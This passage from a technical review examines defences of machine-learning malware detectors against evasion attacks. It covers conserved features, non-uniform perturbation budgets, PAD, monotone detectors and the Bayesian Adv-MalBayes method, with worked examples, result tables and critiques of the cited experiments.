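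### Holding essential features fixed

When Tong and colleagues stopped their feature-space attack from deleting parts that a malicious PDF needs, the hardened detectors improved. They call the protected features conserved, meaning that changing one of them by itself breaks the malicious behaviour. If $C$ is the set of conserved features, the training attack becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to }\delta_i=0\text{ for every } i\in C$$

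As before, $f$ is positive when the detector classifies the file as malicious. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving far from the original file.

Finding $C$ requires a sandbox, but only before training starts. For each malicious file, Tong and colleagues delete one object at a time and run what is left. If the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour, the malware didn't need that object. If the behaviour stops, they replace the object with one from a benign file and run the file again. A feature counts as conserved for that file only if the malicious behaviour disappears both times. The conserved features differ between files, so they then merge the lists, dropping any feature that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in.

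This left eight conserved features out of 6,087 in SL2013, seven out of 961 in Hidost and four out of 135 in the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. About half of them concern JavaScript, and one records only that the file has a list of pages. Benign files have pages too, so this feature hardly helps to distinguish them from malicious files, and the usual statistical methods for selecting features miss it. When Tong and colleagues used a linear classifier to pick the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. It had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved features.

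The results depend on which features are held fixed, in ways that are hard to predict. Holding only the JavaScript features fixed raised SL2013's robustness to EvadeML from 87% to 100% but lowered Hidost's from 100% to 53%.

An attacker may also be able to hide a conserved feature. The attack that disguises keywords hides all four of PDFRate's conserved features from the feature extractor, and a classifier that used only those four caught none of the altered files. The detector trained on all 135 features, with those four held fixed in the training attack, still caught 98%. Holding a feature fixed in the training attack therefore doesn't make the detector rely on that feature alone.

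The main weakness is that the definition of a conserved feature only works for yes-or-no features. An object is either in a PDF or not, but it is unclear what it would mean to conserve a byte frequency or a file size. Most of EMBER's features are numbers of this kind.

### Giving each feature its own budget

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, let numeric features change by different amounts. They replace the ball with

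$$\{\delta:\lVert W\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $W$ is a matrix that the defender chooses. If $W$ has weights $w_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, feature $i$ can change by at most $\varepsilon/w_i$. PGD runs as usual except for the projection, which now shrinks a change that is too large by the factor $\varepsilon/\lVert W\delta\rVert_2$. This adds very little computation.

One way to choose the weights is to ask an expert which features an attack can affect and mask the others so they cannot change. Another is to allow larger changes to more important features, with importance measured by a feature's correlation with the malware label or by its contribution to the model's score (its Shapley value).

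A third choice limits the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, so it also accounts for how features vary together. Suppose file size and code size have each been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, because few files in the data have one size high and the other low. In the uniform ball, both changes have the same distance, 1.41.

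Erdemir and colleagues trained a neural network on EMBER with each kind of budget and tested it on 9,000 Windows malware files altered by the winning attacks from a 2019 competition. These attacks add bytes, some chosen step by step to lower a model's score and others copied from a licence agreement or set to a constant. The table shows the share of altered files that each network detected. Each column compares budgets that allow about the same average change.

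| Budget | Average change 0.1 | 6.7 | 18 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 82.7% | 86.3% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| By correlation with the label | 85.3% | 88.2% | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| By Shapley value | 85.2% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis, benign files only | 85.4% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Expert's mask | 85.3% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 95.8% |

Without adversarial training, the network caught 73%. Every non-uniform budget in the table beats the uniform one at the same size, but the data-derived budgets beat it only slightly. If a defender picks the best size for each budget, the uniform one reaches 90.2% and the best data-derived one (Mahalanobis, at a size of 11) reaches 90.9%. At the two largest sizes, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 96.6% to between 94.9% and 95.8%.

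Only the mask made a large difference. Erdemir and colleagues designed it knowing that the test attacks add bytes, so it lets PGD change only the three groups of features that added bytes affect. That is a reasonable way to defend against padding, but the 95.8% does not measure robustness to attacks that change other features.

The experiment also used attack files made in advance. The step-by-step attacks targeted three other models, including the ordinary network, and the simple padding targeted none. No attacker searched for weaknesses in the hardened networks, so the detection rates are probably too high.

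On PDF files, the Mahalanobis budget raised the detector's detection rate on files altered by EvadeML from 11.1% to 92.9%, compared with 87.4% for the uniform budget. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99.5% to 97.8%, which means about four and a half times as many errors.

Erdemir and colleagues justify the Mahalanobis budget with a theorem that limiting this distance keeps the altered vectors statistically plausible if the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. But malware features such as hashed function names are far from Gaussian. More importantly, an attacker needs only a working file, not a plausible one. Appending 600 KB of text to a 400 KB program is unusual but easy, and the Mahalanobis budget may exclude such changes just as the ball did.

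### Learning which features belong together

In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) try to learn from data which feature combinations an Android app can have. In the toy Drebin example, a working app that used the weather and map addresses also had to open a network connection. If nearly all training apps that contain such addresses also open connections, a learning method can infer that these features belong together. A vector with the addresses but no connection then violates a learned constraint.

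Bostani and colleagues first used their constraints to check incoming vectors, which detected 89.6% of adversarial examples on average across several attacks. They then used the constraints in adversarial training, generating only altered vectors that satisfy them. This protected the detector better than training with uniform or non-uniform budgets. Training on a wide variety of such vectors improved robustness by 77.9% against working apps altered in ways not included in training. This method was also up to 70 times faster than training on working apps.

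The improvement on unfamiliar alterations is encouraging, because training on one program-altering attack tends to fail on them. But the method learns only loose "constraints", which describe what apps usually look like. The check can catch real attacks only because the constraints are loose in this way. A rule that held for every app that can run would also hold for a working adversarial app, so it would never flag one.

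The same looseness is a drawback for training. An attacker who writes unusual code, such as code that stores an address but never connects to it, can produce feature vectors that the learned rules exclude. The detector will not have trained on those vectors, so the coverage condition fails again.

### Adding a detector for unusual inputs

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, leave the attacker free to ignore side effects during training, so that the search covers more than real programs can do. To make up for this, they add a second model that learns what ordinary feature vectors look like and scores how far an input departs from them. The two models decide together:

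| Second model | Malware detector says | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input looks ordinary | Benign or malicious | The detector's verdict stands |
| Input looks unusual | Malicious | Malicious |
| Input looks unusual | Benign | Not sure: the file needs further analysis |

An attacker who knows about both models has to evade both. If $\psi(x')$ is the second model's score for the altered vector $x'$, such an adaptive attack can look for the vector that maximises

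$$L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,\psi(x')$$

PAD trains the detector against attacks whose objective rewards misleading the detector and subtracts a penalty for looking unusual.

The second model also makes the search for the worst case more reliable. An ordinary network's loss can have many separate peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one. Li and colleagues made $\psi$ in the second model convex, like a bowl. Suppose that, in any direction, the second derivative of the loss is at most 3 and that of $\psi$ is at least 2. With $\lambda=2$, the second derivative of the whole expression is at most $3-4=-1$, so the expression has a single peak and following the gradient leads there.

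This guarantee requires a smooth detector and a large enough $\lambda$. It also applies to the penalised expression, whereas a real attacker only has to keep $\psi$ below the alarm threshold. A reliable search produces better training examples, but it doesn't prove that no evasion exists.

Li and colleagues tested PAD on two sets of Android apps, Drebin and Malscan, with 13 attacks that ignored the second model and 18 that took it into account. Its accuracy was at least 81.18% under 30 attacks on Drebin and at least 83.45% under 27 attacks on Malscan. PAD lowered accuracy by less than 2.16 percentage points when there was no attack. On altered apps that still ran, it did better than some commercial scanners, including Symantec's, about as well as Microsoft's, and worse than Avira's and ESET's. The comparison favours the commercial products, because the attacker knew PAD's features but not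 theirs.

Files that PAD labels "not sure" need further examination. The second model also flags a small share of ordinary files. If it flagged 0.5% of benign files and the detector called all of those benign, a company scanning ten million benign files would have 50,000 to examine further.

The defence failed against a mimicry attack, which adds features to malware to make it resemble a chosen benign app. The attacker repeats this with 30 benign apps on Drebin and 10 on Malscan, and keeps a version that evades detection. The second model helps little here because a vector that closely resembles a benign app's doesn't look unusual.

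### When retraining cannot help

If malware can take on the same feature vector as a benign file, no classifier can flag one without flagging the other. In the toy example of the detector for encrypted data and text, appending 320 KB of text to the 400 KB malicious file raises its share of text to 50%, the same as the benign file's. A detector that measured only the share of text could not be trained to separate the two. If it also measures the share of encrypted data, the files still differ (44% for the malicious file, 20% for the benign one), and retraining can move the boundary between them.

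Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, express this difference in a formula. Take the classifier that makes the fewest errors on ordinary files. Let $e_0$ be its error rate on those files and $e_1$ its error rate once the attacker has altered the malware. Let $e_2$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the altered data. The damage done by the attack then has two parts:

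$$e_1-e_0=(e_2-e_0)+(e_1-e_2)$$

The increase in error that an attack causes can be split into feature vulnerability, which remains even with the best retrained classifier, and learning vulnerability, which is the only part adversarial training can repair. For example, if an attack raised the error rate from 2% to 50% and the best retrained classifier still made 30% errors, feature vulnerability would account for 28 points of the increase and learning vulnerability for 20.

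To see which part dominates in practice, Maiorca and colleagues built a detector for Flash files, a format once common for animations and games on websites. The detector counted items such as images, scripts and calls to system functions. It used the 50 features that best separated malicious from benign files and capped each count at 10. The attack could only add items.

After 100 additions, the attack completely evaded the support vector machines (classifiers that look for a wide gap between two groups) at a 5% false-alarm rate. A random forest still caught 40%, but the attack had targeted a different model and may not have transferred well. Retraining on 3,000 altered files helped only a little.

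Maiorca and colleagues blame the features. They estimated how much the altered malware overlapped with benign files and used that estimate to calculate an upper bound on the error rate of the best possible classifier. The table shows how much the attack raised that bound.

| Additions | Attack on the original detector | Attack on the retrained detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
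| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

Retraining thus pushed the attack closer to benign files, as expected if the detector had learned to block the easier ways of evading it. But the estimate assumes that both groups of files follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape, and a higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error. The researchers also retrained only once, on a fixed batch, and further rounds might have helped. The formula is sound, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage no retraining could undo.

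If the problem lies in the features, the defender has to change them. Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, likewise argues that classifiers learn misleading patterns and that features should correspond more closely to what malware does.

### Detectors that added content cannot fool

Many of the changes an attacker can automate add content, such as bytes, sections or unused code. A detector is immune to these additions if they never lower its malware score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* derives such a detector from two conditions. The feature mapping must be monotone, meaning no alteration available to the attacker lowers any feature. The classifier must also be monotone, meaning raising a feature never lowers the malware score.

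The proof takes one line. If the attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$, then

$$\varphi(P)\le\varphi(P')\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(\varphi(P))\le p(\varphi(P'))$$

where $p$ is the detector's malware score and the first inequality holds for every feature. If the detector flags $P$, it also flags $P'$, however many alterations the attacker makes. There is no budget, so the padding that escaped every ball is covered.

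The toy detector for encrypted data and text used each one's share of the file. Shares are not monotone, because appending text lowers the share of encrypted data. The last column of the table shows a detector that instead uses the amount of encrypted data, which is monotone. It multiplies the encrypted kilobytes by 0.01, subtracts 1.5 and flags the file if the result is positive.

| File | Encrypted (KB) | Text (KB) | Score from shares | Score from amounts |
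| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware, 400 KB | 320 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Same malware with 600 KB of text appended | 320 | 640 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Benign file, 400 KB | 80 | 200 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Benign file, 2,000 KB | 400 | 1,000 | −0.6 | 2.5 |

Padding no longer helps the attacker, but the detector now flags the large benign file. Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because the large benign file contains more encrypted data and more text than the malware. Any monotone detector that uses only these two amounts must therefore score it at least as high as the malware. A monotone detector can never lower a file's score for containing harmless content, since an attacker could have added that content.

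The paper measured the downside of this approach on Windows files, testing on 550 malware families absent from training. It used 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and of imported functions. Robustness in the table is the share of 200 malicious files that resisted all eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds.

| Features | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
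| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |

Most of the robustness came from the choice of features. A monotone classifier on EMBER's features gained no robustness, because attackers can easily lower many of them, such as byte frequencies. With the 40 chosen features, ordinary boosted trees resisted attacks 99% of the time. Making them monotone raised this to 100% but lowered the AUC by 16 points. The experiment didn't measure detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, but a detector with an AUC of 76.2% would either miss most malware or raise more false alarms than users accept.

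However, the 99% holds only for eight attacks given a minute each, and an attacker who searches for longer might do better. The monotone detector's guarantee holds for any search, as long as the attacker makes only the alterations that the defender assumed.

That assumption excludes replacement. In the paper's example, an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. This lowers the count of CreateFile calls and raises the count of CreateFileEx calls, so neither condition helps. But the sum of the two counts stays the same, so a detector could safely use it.

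The same paper's second method, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, with weights chosen so that no alteration in the examples lowers any of the sums. A monotone network then classifies the result. If the examples include every shift in the features that an attack can cause, the detector is provably robust, because the effects of several alterations add up. This condition can fail for real attacks. For example, appending the same bytes shifts the byte frequencies differently in every file, so no finite list covers all the shifts.

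Using 1,033 altered files and EMBER's features, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. Adding adversarial training raised the robustness to 100% but lowered the AUC to 85.5%. Two simpler methods using the same files did as well or better. Ordinary adversarial training of boosted trees gave an AUC of 97.6% and stopped about 95% of attacks. A random forest restricted to the features that no attack in the examples had lowered reached an AUC of 95.2% and a robustness of 100%, but it is not monotone and so has no guarantee of robustness. All three methods were tested on the same kinds of attack they had learned from, which inflates their results equally.

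The paper also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. Monotone detectors therefore need not be inaccurate in principle, but the proof gives no way of finding the right features, because the processed feature can be the robust detector's own classification.

Android apps are a more natural setting for the idea. A Drebin-style detector uses the set of permissions, function calls and addresses found in an app, and transplanting benign code only adds to that set. *More Is Never Less* (2026) develops monotone detectors for such features and tests them on 224,965 apps from four years of Google Play. The guarantee still depends on the attacker leaving the original code alone, because packing a program can hide the features that identified it as malware.

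## What does a Bayesian network add to adversarial training?

Doan and colleagues built a training method, Adv-MalBayes, on Lemma 1. It trains several copies of a neural network together on adversarial feature vectors, pushes the copies' weights apart and averages their scores. The reason for using several networks comes from Bayesian statistics.

### A probability for every setting of the weights

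Ordinary training ends with one setting of a network's weights. Many other settings would fit the training data nearly as well, but they may disagree about a new file, especially one unlike any in the data. A Bayesian neural network takes all the settings into account and gives each one a probability:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(\theta)\prod_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}p(y\mid x,\theta)$$

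The prior $p(\theta)$ is the setting's probability before any data come in, and it usually favours small weights. The product is the probability that the setting assigns to the correct labels of all the training files. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and gives the posterior. To score a file, the network averages the scores from all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability.

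Suppose a toy detector had only three possible settings, all equally probable beforehand:

| Setting | Probability of the correct training labels | Posterior | Malware score for a new file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.08 | 50% | 0.9 |
| B | 0.06 | 37.5% | 0.4 |
| C | 0.02 | 12.5% | 0.2 |

Ordinary training would choose setting A and score the file 0.9. The Bayesian average is 0.625, because B and C also fit the training data to some extent and give the file much lower scores.

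Computing $Z$ is infeasible for a real network because the sum includes every possible setting of the weights. A million weights with only ten possible values each would have $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior. The reference method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), moves through the possible settings so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight. It works for large networks, but it typically covers only the area around one good setting, while the posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks.

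### Particles that push each other apart

Adv-MalBayes uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which represents the posterior by $n$ complete settings of the weights, called particles. All of them train at the same time. The update for particle $i$, with step size $\rho$, is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\rho\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}L(\theta_j,x_{adv},y)-\frac{\gamma}{n}\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big]$$

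The kernel $k$ measures how close two particles are:

$$k(\theta,\theta')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical particles and falls towards 0 with distance. The width $h$ is the median distance between the particles, recomputed at every step, so a pair at the median distance always has a kernel value of about 0.61.

The first term in the brackets is a shared gradient. It moves particle $i$ in the direction that lowers its own loss and in the directions that lower the other particles' losses, with nearer particles counting for more. By itself, this term would tend to draw the particles towards the same solution. The second term is the repulsion, which moves particle $i$ away from particle $j$ with a strength that the designer sets through $\gamma$.

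A network with a single weight shows both effects. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, so the best value is 3, and start two particles at 1 and 2, with $\rho=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$. One step gives:

| Update | Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Each trained separately | 1.20 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| Shared gradient only | 1.26 | 2.22 | 0.96 |
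| Shared gradient and repulsion | 1.23 | 2.25 | 1.02 |

Both particles approach 3 in every version, but only the repulsion keeps them from drawing closer together.

However, distance between weights is a crude measure of how different two networks are. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections can change its weights a great deal without changing its predictions, so two particles can be far apart and still make the same mistakes. The shared gradient has a related problem. If ten particles are all about equally far apart, each one's own gradient gets only about 15% of the total weighting in its update, and the rest goes to gradients from networks whose hidden units may have quite different functions.

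### How Adv-MalBayes trains and predicts

For each batch of feature vectors, Adv-MalBayes goes through these steps:

1. It computes the gradient of every particle's loss with respect to the features, then averages the gradients over the particles.
2. It uses the signs of this average for a PGD step, then repeats both steps.
3. It updates all the particles by SVGD on the altered vectors, with their correct labels.

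The attack step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+B_\varepsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_xL(\theta_i,x^t,y)\Big)\Big)$$

After training, the detector scores a file by averaging the particles' malware probabilities.

Averaging the particles' scores is meant to catch altered files that fool a single particle. If three particles score an altered file 0.35, 0.80 and 0.71, the first one misses it, but the average is 0.62 and the detector raises an alarm. This works only if the particles have different weaknesses. Different weights don't guarantee that, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

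The particles do not approximate a posterior in the usual sense, because Bayes' theorem starts from fixed data, whereas here the altered vectors change with the particles. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that earlier adversarially trained Bayesian networks, including one by Doan and others for images, depart from proper Bayesian inference. The detector's departure from standard Bayesian inference doesn't make it less robust, but it weakens the case for attributing its robustness to Bayesian statistics.

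### Results against feature-space attacks

Doan and colleagues compared Adv-MalBayes with a single network of the same design, adversarially trained in the same feature space. They used SOREL-20M, a set of 20 million samples that Harang and Rudd published, and the smaller EMBER dataset. The table gives the share of malware each detector detected under PGD.

| Attack budget | SOREL-20M, single network | SOREL-20M, Adv-MalBayes | EMBER, single network | EMBER, Adv-MalBayes |
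| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.38% | 95.52% | 86.88% | 89.17% |
| 0.03 | 93.31% | 94.20% | 82.44% | 86.73% |
| 0.05 | 89.92% | 90.53% | 79.48% | 84.79% |
| 0.1 | 47.74% | 62.86% | 64.00% | 78.03% |
| 0.2 | 17.34% | 25.42% | 51.32% | 63.06% |
| 0.3 | 13.3% | 23.10% | 42.77% | 52.63% |

On SOREL-20M the two detectors are nearly equal up to a budget of 0.05. The Bayesian detector leads by 15 points at 0.1 and by about 10 at 0.3, though at 0.3 it misses more than three quarters of the malware. On EMBER it leads at every budget, including zero, so part of its advantage there comes from detecting ordinary malware better.

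Without attacks, averaging over particles raised the detection rate on SOREL-20M by up to 20 percentage points at low false-alarm rates. The robustness figures are harder to interpret because Doan and colleagues measured them at a score threshold of 0.5 rather than at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The figures also vary between versions of the same detector. In a separate test, another Adv-MalBayes network caught 69.96% under PGD at a budget of 0.1, seven points more than the one in the table. This difference is nearly half the size of Adv-MalBayes's lead over the single network.

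Doan and colleagues used this second network to argue that robustness to PGD carries over to other attacks. Under FGSM it caught 92.20% at a budget of 0.3, compared with 30.79% under PGD. But FGSM is the one-step version of PGD, so the network's success against it is unsurprising. The network also caught slightly more at a budget of 0.1 (95.24%) than at 0.05 (94.87%). A larger budget can't make the worst case easier for the defender, so FGSM's single step evidently missed stronger attacks.

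### Results on altered programs

Two further tests used malware whose files had been altered, not just their feature vectors. Set A has 7,137 malicious programs from an earlier study of packing, each padded with 100,000 identical bytes in a new section. Set B has 1,001 of the files that Erdemir and colleagues released, altered by a greedy search for bytes that lower a detector's score.

| Detector | Set A | Set B |
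| --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER's decision trees (LightGBM) | 92.5% | 11.2% |
| MalConv | 29.2% | – |
| Single network | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Bayesian network | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Single network, adversarially trained | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Adv-MalBayes | 99.9% | 99.9% |

(Set B consists of feature vectors, which MalConv can't read.)

Adv-MalBayes missed about seven files in set A and one in set B, while the adversarially trained single network missed about 530 and 80. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from adversarial training. Without it, the Bayesian network gained only 3 points on set A and 8 on set B.

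Set A is an easy test, since the decision trees reached 92.5% with no defence, almost the same as the adversarially trained single network. The trees failed on set B, but neither set contains an attack on Adv-MalBayes. The padding in set A is the same for every file and targets no model, and Erdemir and colleagues released their files two years before Adv-MalBayes appeared. Doan and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, who would search for changes that lower the average score of that detector's particles.

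The 99.9% is also odd because the detector caught only 95.5% of unaltered malware on SOREL-20M and 89.2% on EMBER, so it did better on malware that someone had tried to disguise. The programs in the two sets of disguised malware may be easier to recognise than average. Or the detector may have learned to treat large blocks of padding as suspicious, and might therefore also flag benign programs that contain them. Both sets contain only malware, so the results on them can't show which explanation is right.

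### A bound that also holds for one network

Doan and colleagues explain the robustness of their method with a theorem. Let $R$ be the chance of a wrong label on ordinary files, if one draws each label at random according to the detector's probabilities, and let $R_{adv}$ be the same for the altered files. Then

$$|R_{adv}-R|\;\le\;1-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\sum_{c}p(c\mid x,\theta)\,\log p(c\mid x_{adv},\theta)\Big)\Big]$$

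where $c$ is either "malicious" or "benign". If the right-hand side is small, altering files adds few errors.

Take one malicious file and a detector that is 95% confident it is malicious, falling to 60% after the alteration. The chance of a wrong label rises from 0.05 to 0.40, a gap of 0.35. The sum in the formula is

$$0.95\ln 0.60+0.05\ln 0.40\approx-0.531$$

and the bound is $1-e^{-0.531}\approx0.41$, which does exceed the gap.

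The theorem works because, if we draw one label for the original file and another for the altered one, the second can be wrong while the first is right only if the two labels differ. The chance of that is $1-(0.95\times0.60+0.05\times0.40)=0.41$. The theorem's logarithm and exponential replace this number with a very slightly larger one that is easier to minimise during training.

The inequality still holds for a single network, where the posterior puts all its probability on one setting of $\theta$ and the average over $\theta$ disappears. Disagreement among particles doesn't tighten the bound. Because the formula averages the logarithms before taking the exponential, its bound is at least as large as the average of the particles' separate bounds. The theorem supports training on adversarial examples, since that lowers the right-hand side for any network, but it gives no reason to expect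 a Bayesian network to do better.

The guarantee is also loose. If the alteration left the detector's confidence at 95%, the gap would be zero, but the bound would still be 0.18. A small gap also doesn't mean few errors, since a detector that confidently labels both versions of a malicious file benign has a gap near zero. The worked example has a gap even though the actual detector makes no mistake, because 0.95 and 0.60 are both above its threshold of 0.5.

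### Are Bayesian networks robust in themselves?

Doan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Bayesian networks resisted attacks even without adversarial training, mainly *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020). That paper considers directions in which the data never vary. Training data barely constrain how the score changes along such a direction, so each network drawn from the posterior may have a steep slope there that an attacker can exploit. But some networks slope up and others down. With unlimited data and very wide networks, the slopes cancel exactly, so the average gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* and added attacks that use no gradients.

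The experiments seemed to support the theory, but Feng and colleagues found three faults in the published attack code. It averaged the particles' gradients instead of attacking their averaged prediction. It also converted the network's outputs into probabilities twice. Finally, the outputs were so large that rounding turned many gradients into exact zeros, which left PGD with no direction to move in. Correcting these faults reduced accuracy under PGD on handwritten digits from 97.0% to 2.19% for a network trained with HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for one trained by variational inference.

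Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods on three image datasets. PGD reduced accuracy to low single-digit percentages in nearly every case, about the same as for ordinary networks. On the digits, accuracy under attack was 0.57% for the HMC network and 1.10% for the ordinary one. They dispute that real networks are close enough to the infinite limit to benefit from it, but not the mathematics of the limit itself. Their HMC results cover only a small network of about 100,000 weights. But the malware results are consistent with this, since the Bayesian network without adversarial training did barely better than the ordinary one on set A.

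An earlier dispute is closer to Adv-MalBayes because it concerns Bayesian networks that were adversarially trained. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) drew each weight from a learned bell curve and reported better robustness than ordinary adversarial training. Its attack followed the gradient of a single, newly drawn network at each step. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) averaged the gradients over many draws, which gives a steadier direction, and tuned the ordinary adversarially trained network more carefully. The table shows accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs, with budgets on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

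| Network | No attack | Budget 0.035, single draws | Budget 0.035, averaged | Budget 0.07, single draws | Budget 0.07, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

An ordinary network has no random draws, so it has only one figure per budget. The Bayesian network led by 7 to 10 points because the attack was weak. Training on the averaged attack restored a small lead, which Zimmermann thinks may be due to the training settings chosen.

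Doan and colleagues used Zimmermann's averaged attack for both training and testing, so they avoided the flaw he had found. Their method still has the flaw that Feng and colleagues describe, because the attack averages the particles' gradients while the detector averages their scores. Suppose one particle gives an altered malicious file a score of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05. The second is already fooled, so the attack needs to lower the first one's score. But the gradient of a particle's loss is proportional to 1 minus its score, so the attack gives the fooled particle a weight of 0.95 and the other only 0.05. If it followed the gradient of the averaged score instead, each particle's weight would be proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the particle's score, and both would have a weight of 0.0475.

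The two attacks are the same for a single network, because there is nothing to average. The comparison on SOREL-20M and EMBER therefore tested the single network against full-strength PGD, but may have tested Adv-MalBayes against a weaker version. Some of Adv-MalBayes's 15-point lead could disappear under an attack on the averaged score, as Adv-BNN's lead did.

### The missing comparison with an ordinary ensemble

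A set of particles also has an advantage over a single network because it averages several networks. An ordinary ensemble does this too, but its networks are trained separately from different random starting points, without a kernel or repulsion. The main results of Doan and colleagues compare Adv-MalBayes with one adversarially trained network, not with an adversarially trained ensemble of the same size. They report that robustness grows with the number of particles, but we would expect the same of an ordinary ensemble as it gains members.

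*Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same group, makes the comparison without adversarial training. It trained ten particles with SVGD and an ensemble of ten ordinary networks on Android apps. On unaltered apps, SVGD had an AUC of 95.5%, lower than the ensemble's 96.9% and a single network's 96.4%. SVGD was better at flagging altered apps, but that test used the disagreement among the particles rather than their average prediction.

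More evidence comes from image classifiers. *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)* (Doan, Shamsi and colleagues, 2024) compared one network, five ordinary networks and five SVGD particles, all starting from the same pretrained CLIP model. The last column shows Bella, the paper's version of SVGD that uses fewer computing resources.

| Dataset | One network | Ordinary ensemble | SVGD | Bella |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
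| CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue samples) | 90.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| DomainNet (pictures in several styles) | 69.8% | 83.0% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.9% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 78.2% |

The ordinary ensemble provides between 57% and 95% of SVGD's gain over a single network. SVGD adds at most another 0.7 points, which is close to or below the variation between runs. These accuracies were measured without an attack, and repulsion might matter more when an attacker searches for a weakness that all the networks share. But on this evidence, most of the benefit attributed to the Bayesian method could come from averaging several networks of any kind.

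### What the extra particles cost

With $n$ particles, each PGD step and each weight update needs $n$ forward and backward passes instead of one. Running 50 PGD steps on 20 million samples, estimated earlier at one million seconds, would take ten million seconds with ten particles, or 116 days on one processor. This is a lot for feature-space training, but only about a thousandth of the 309 CPU-years needed to make one Disp example per sample. Most of the work can run in parallel.

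Memory also grows in proportion, because training must hold every particle's weights at once. Scoring a file takes $n$ forward passes, but these add little to the total time for a detector with hand-designed features. Extracting the features takes 160 milliseconds per file on average, according to Doan and colleagues, and ten passes through a small network would add less than 10 milliseconds.

Bella reduces the memory. It keeps one pretrained weight matrix $\theta_0$ for all the particles and gives each a small correction of its own:

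$$\theta_i=\theta_0+B_iA_i$$

If $\theta_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With $B_i$ having 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and $A_i$ having 4 rows and 1,000 columns, a particle has only 8,000 weights to train. SVGD then updates the corrections, while the shared matrix stays fixed. For the CLIP model, the savings were large:

| Model | Weights to train | Memory in training | Storage |
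| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 113 million | 5.05 GB | 433 MB |
| SVGD, 5 particles | 567 million | 8.35 GB | 2,222 MB |
| SVGD, 40 particles | 3,510 million | 48.45 GB | 17,735 MB |
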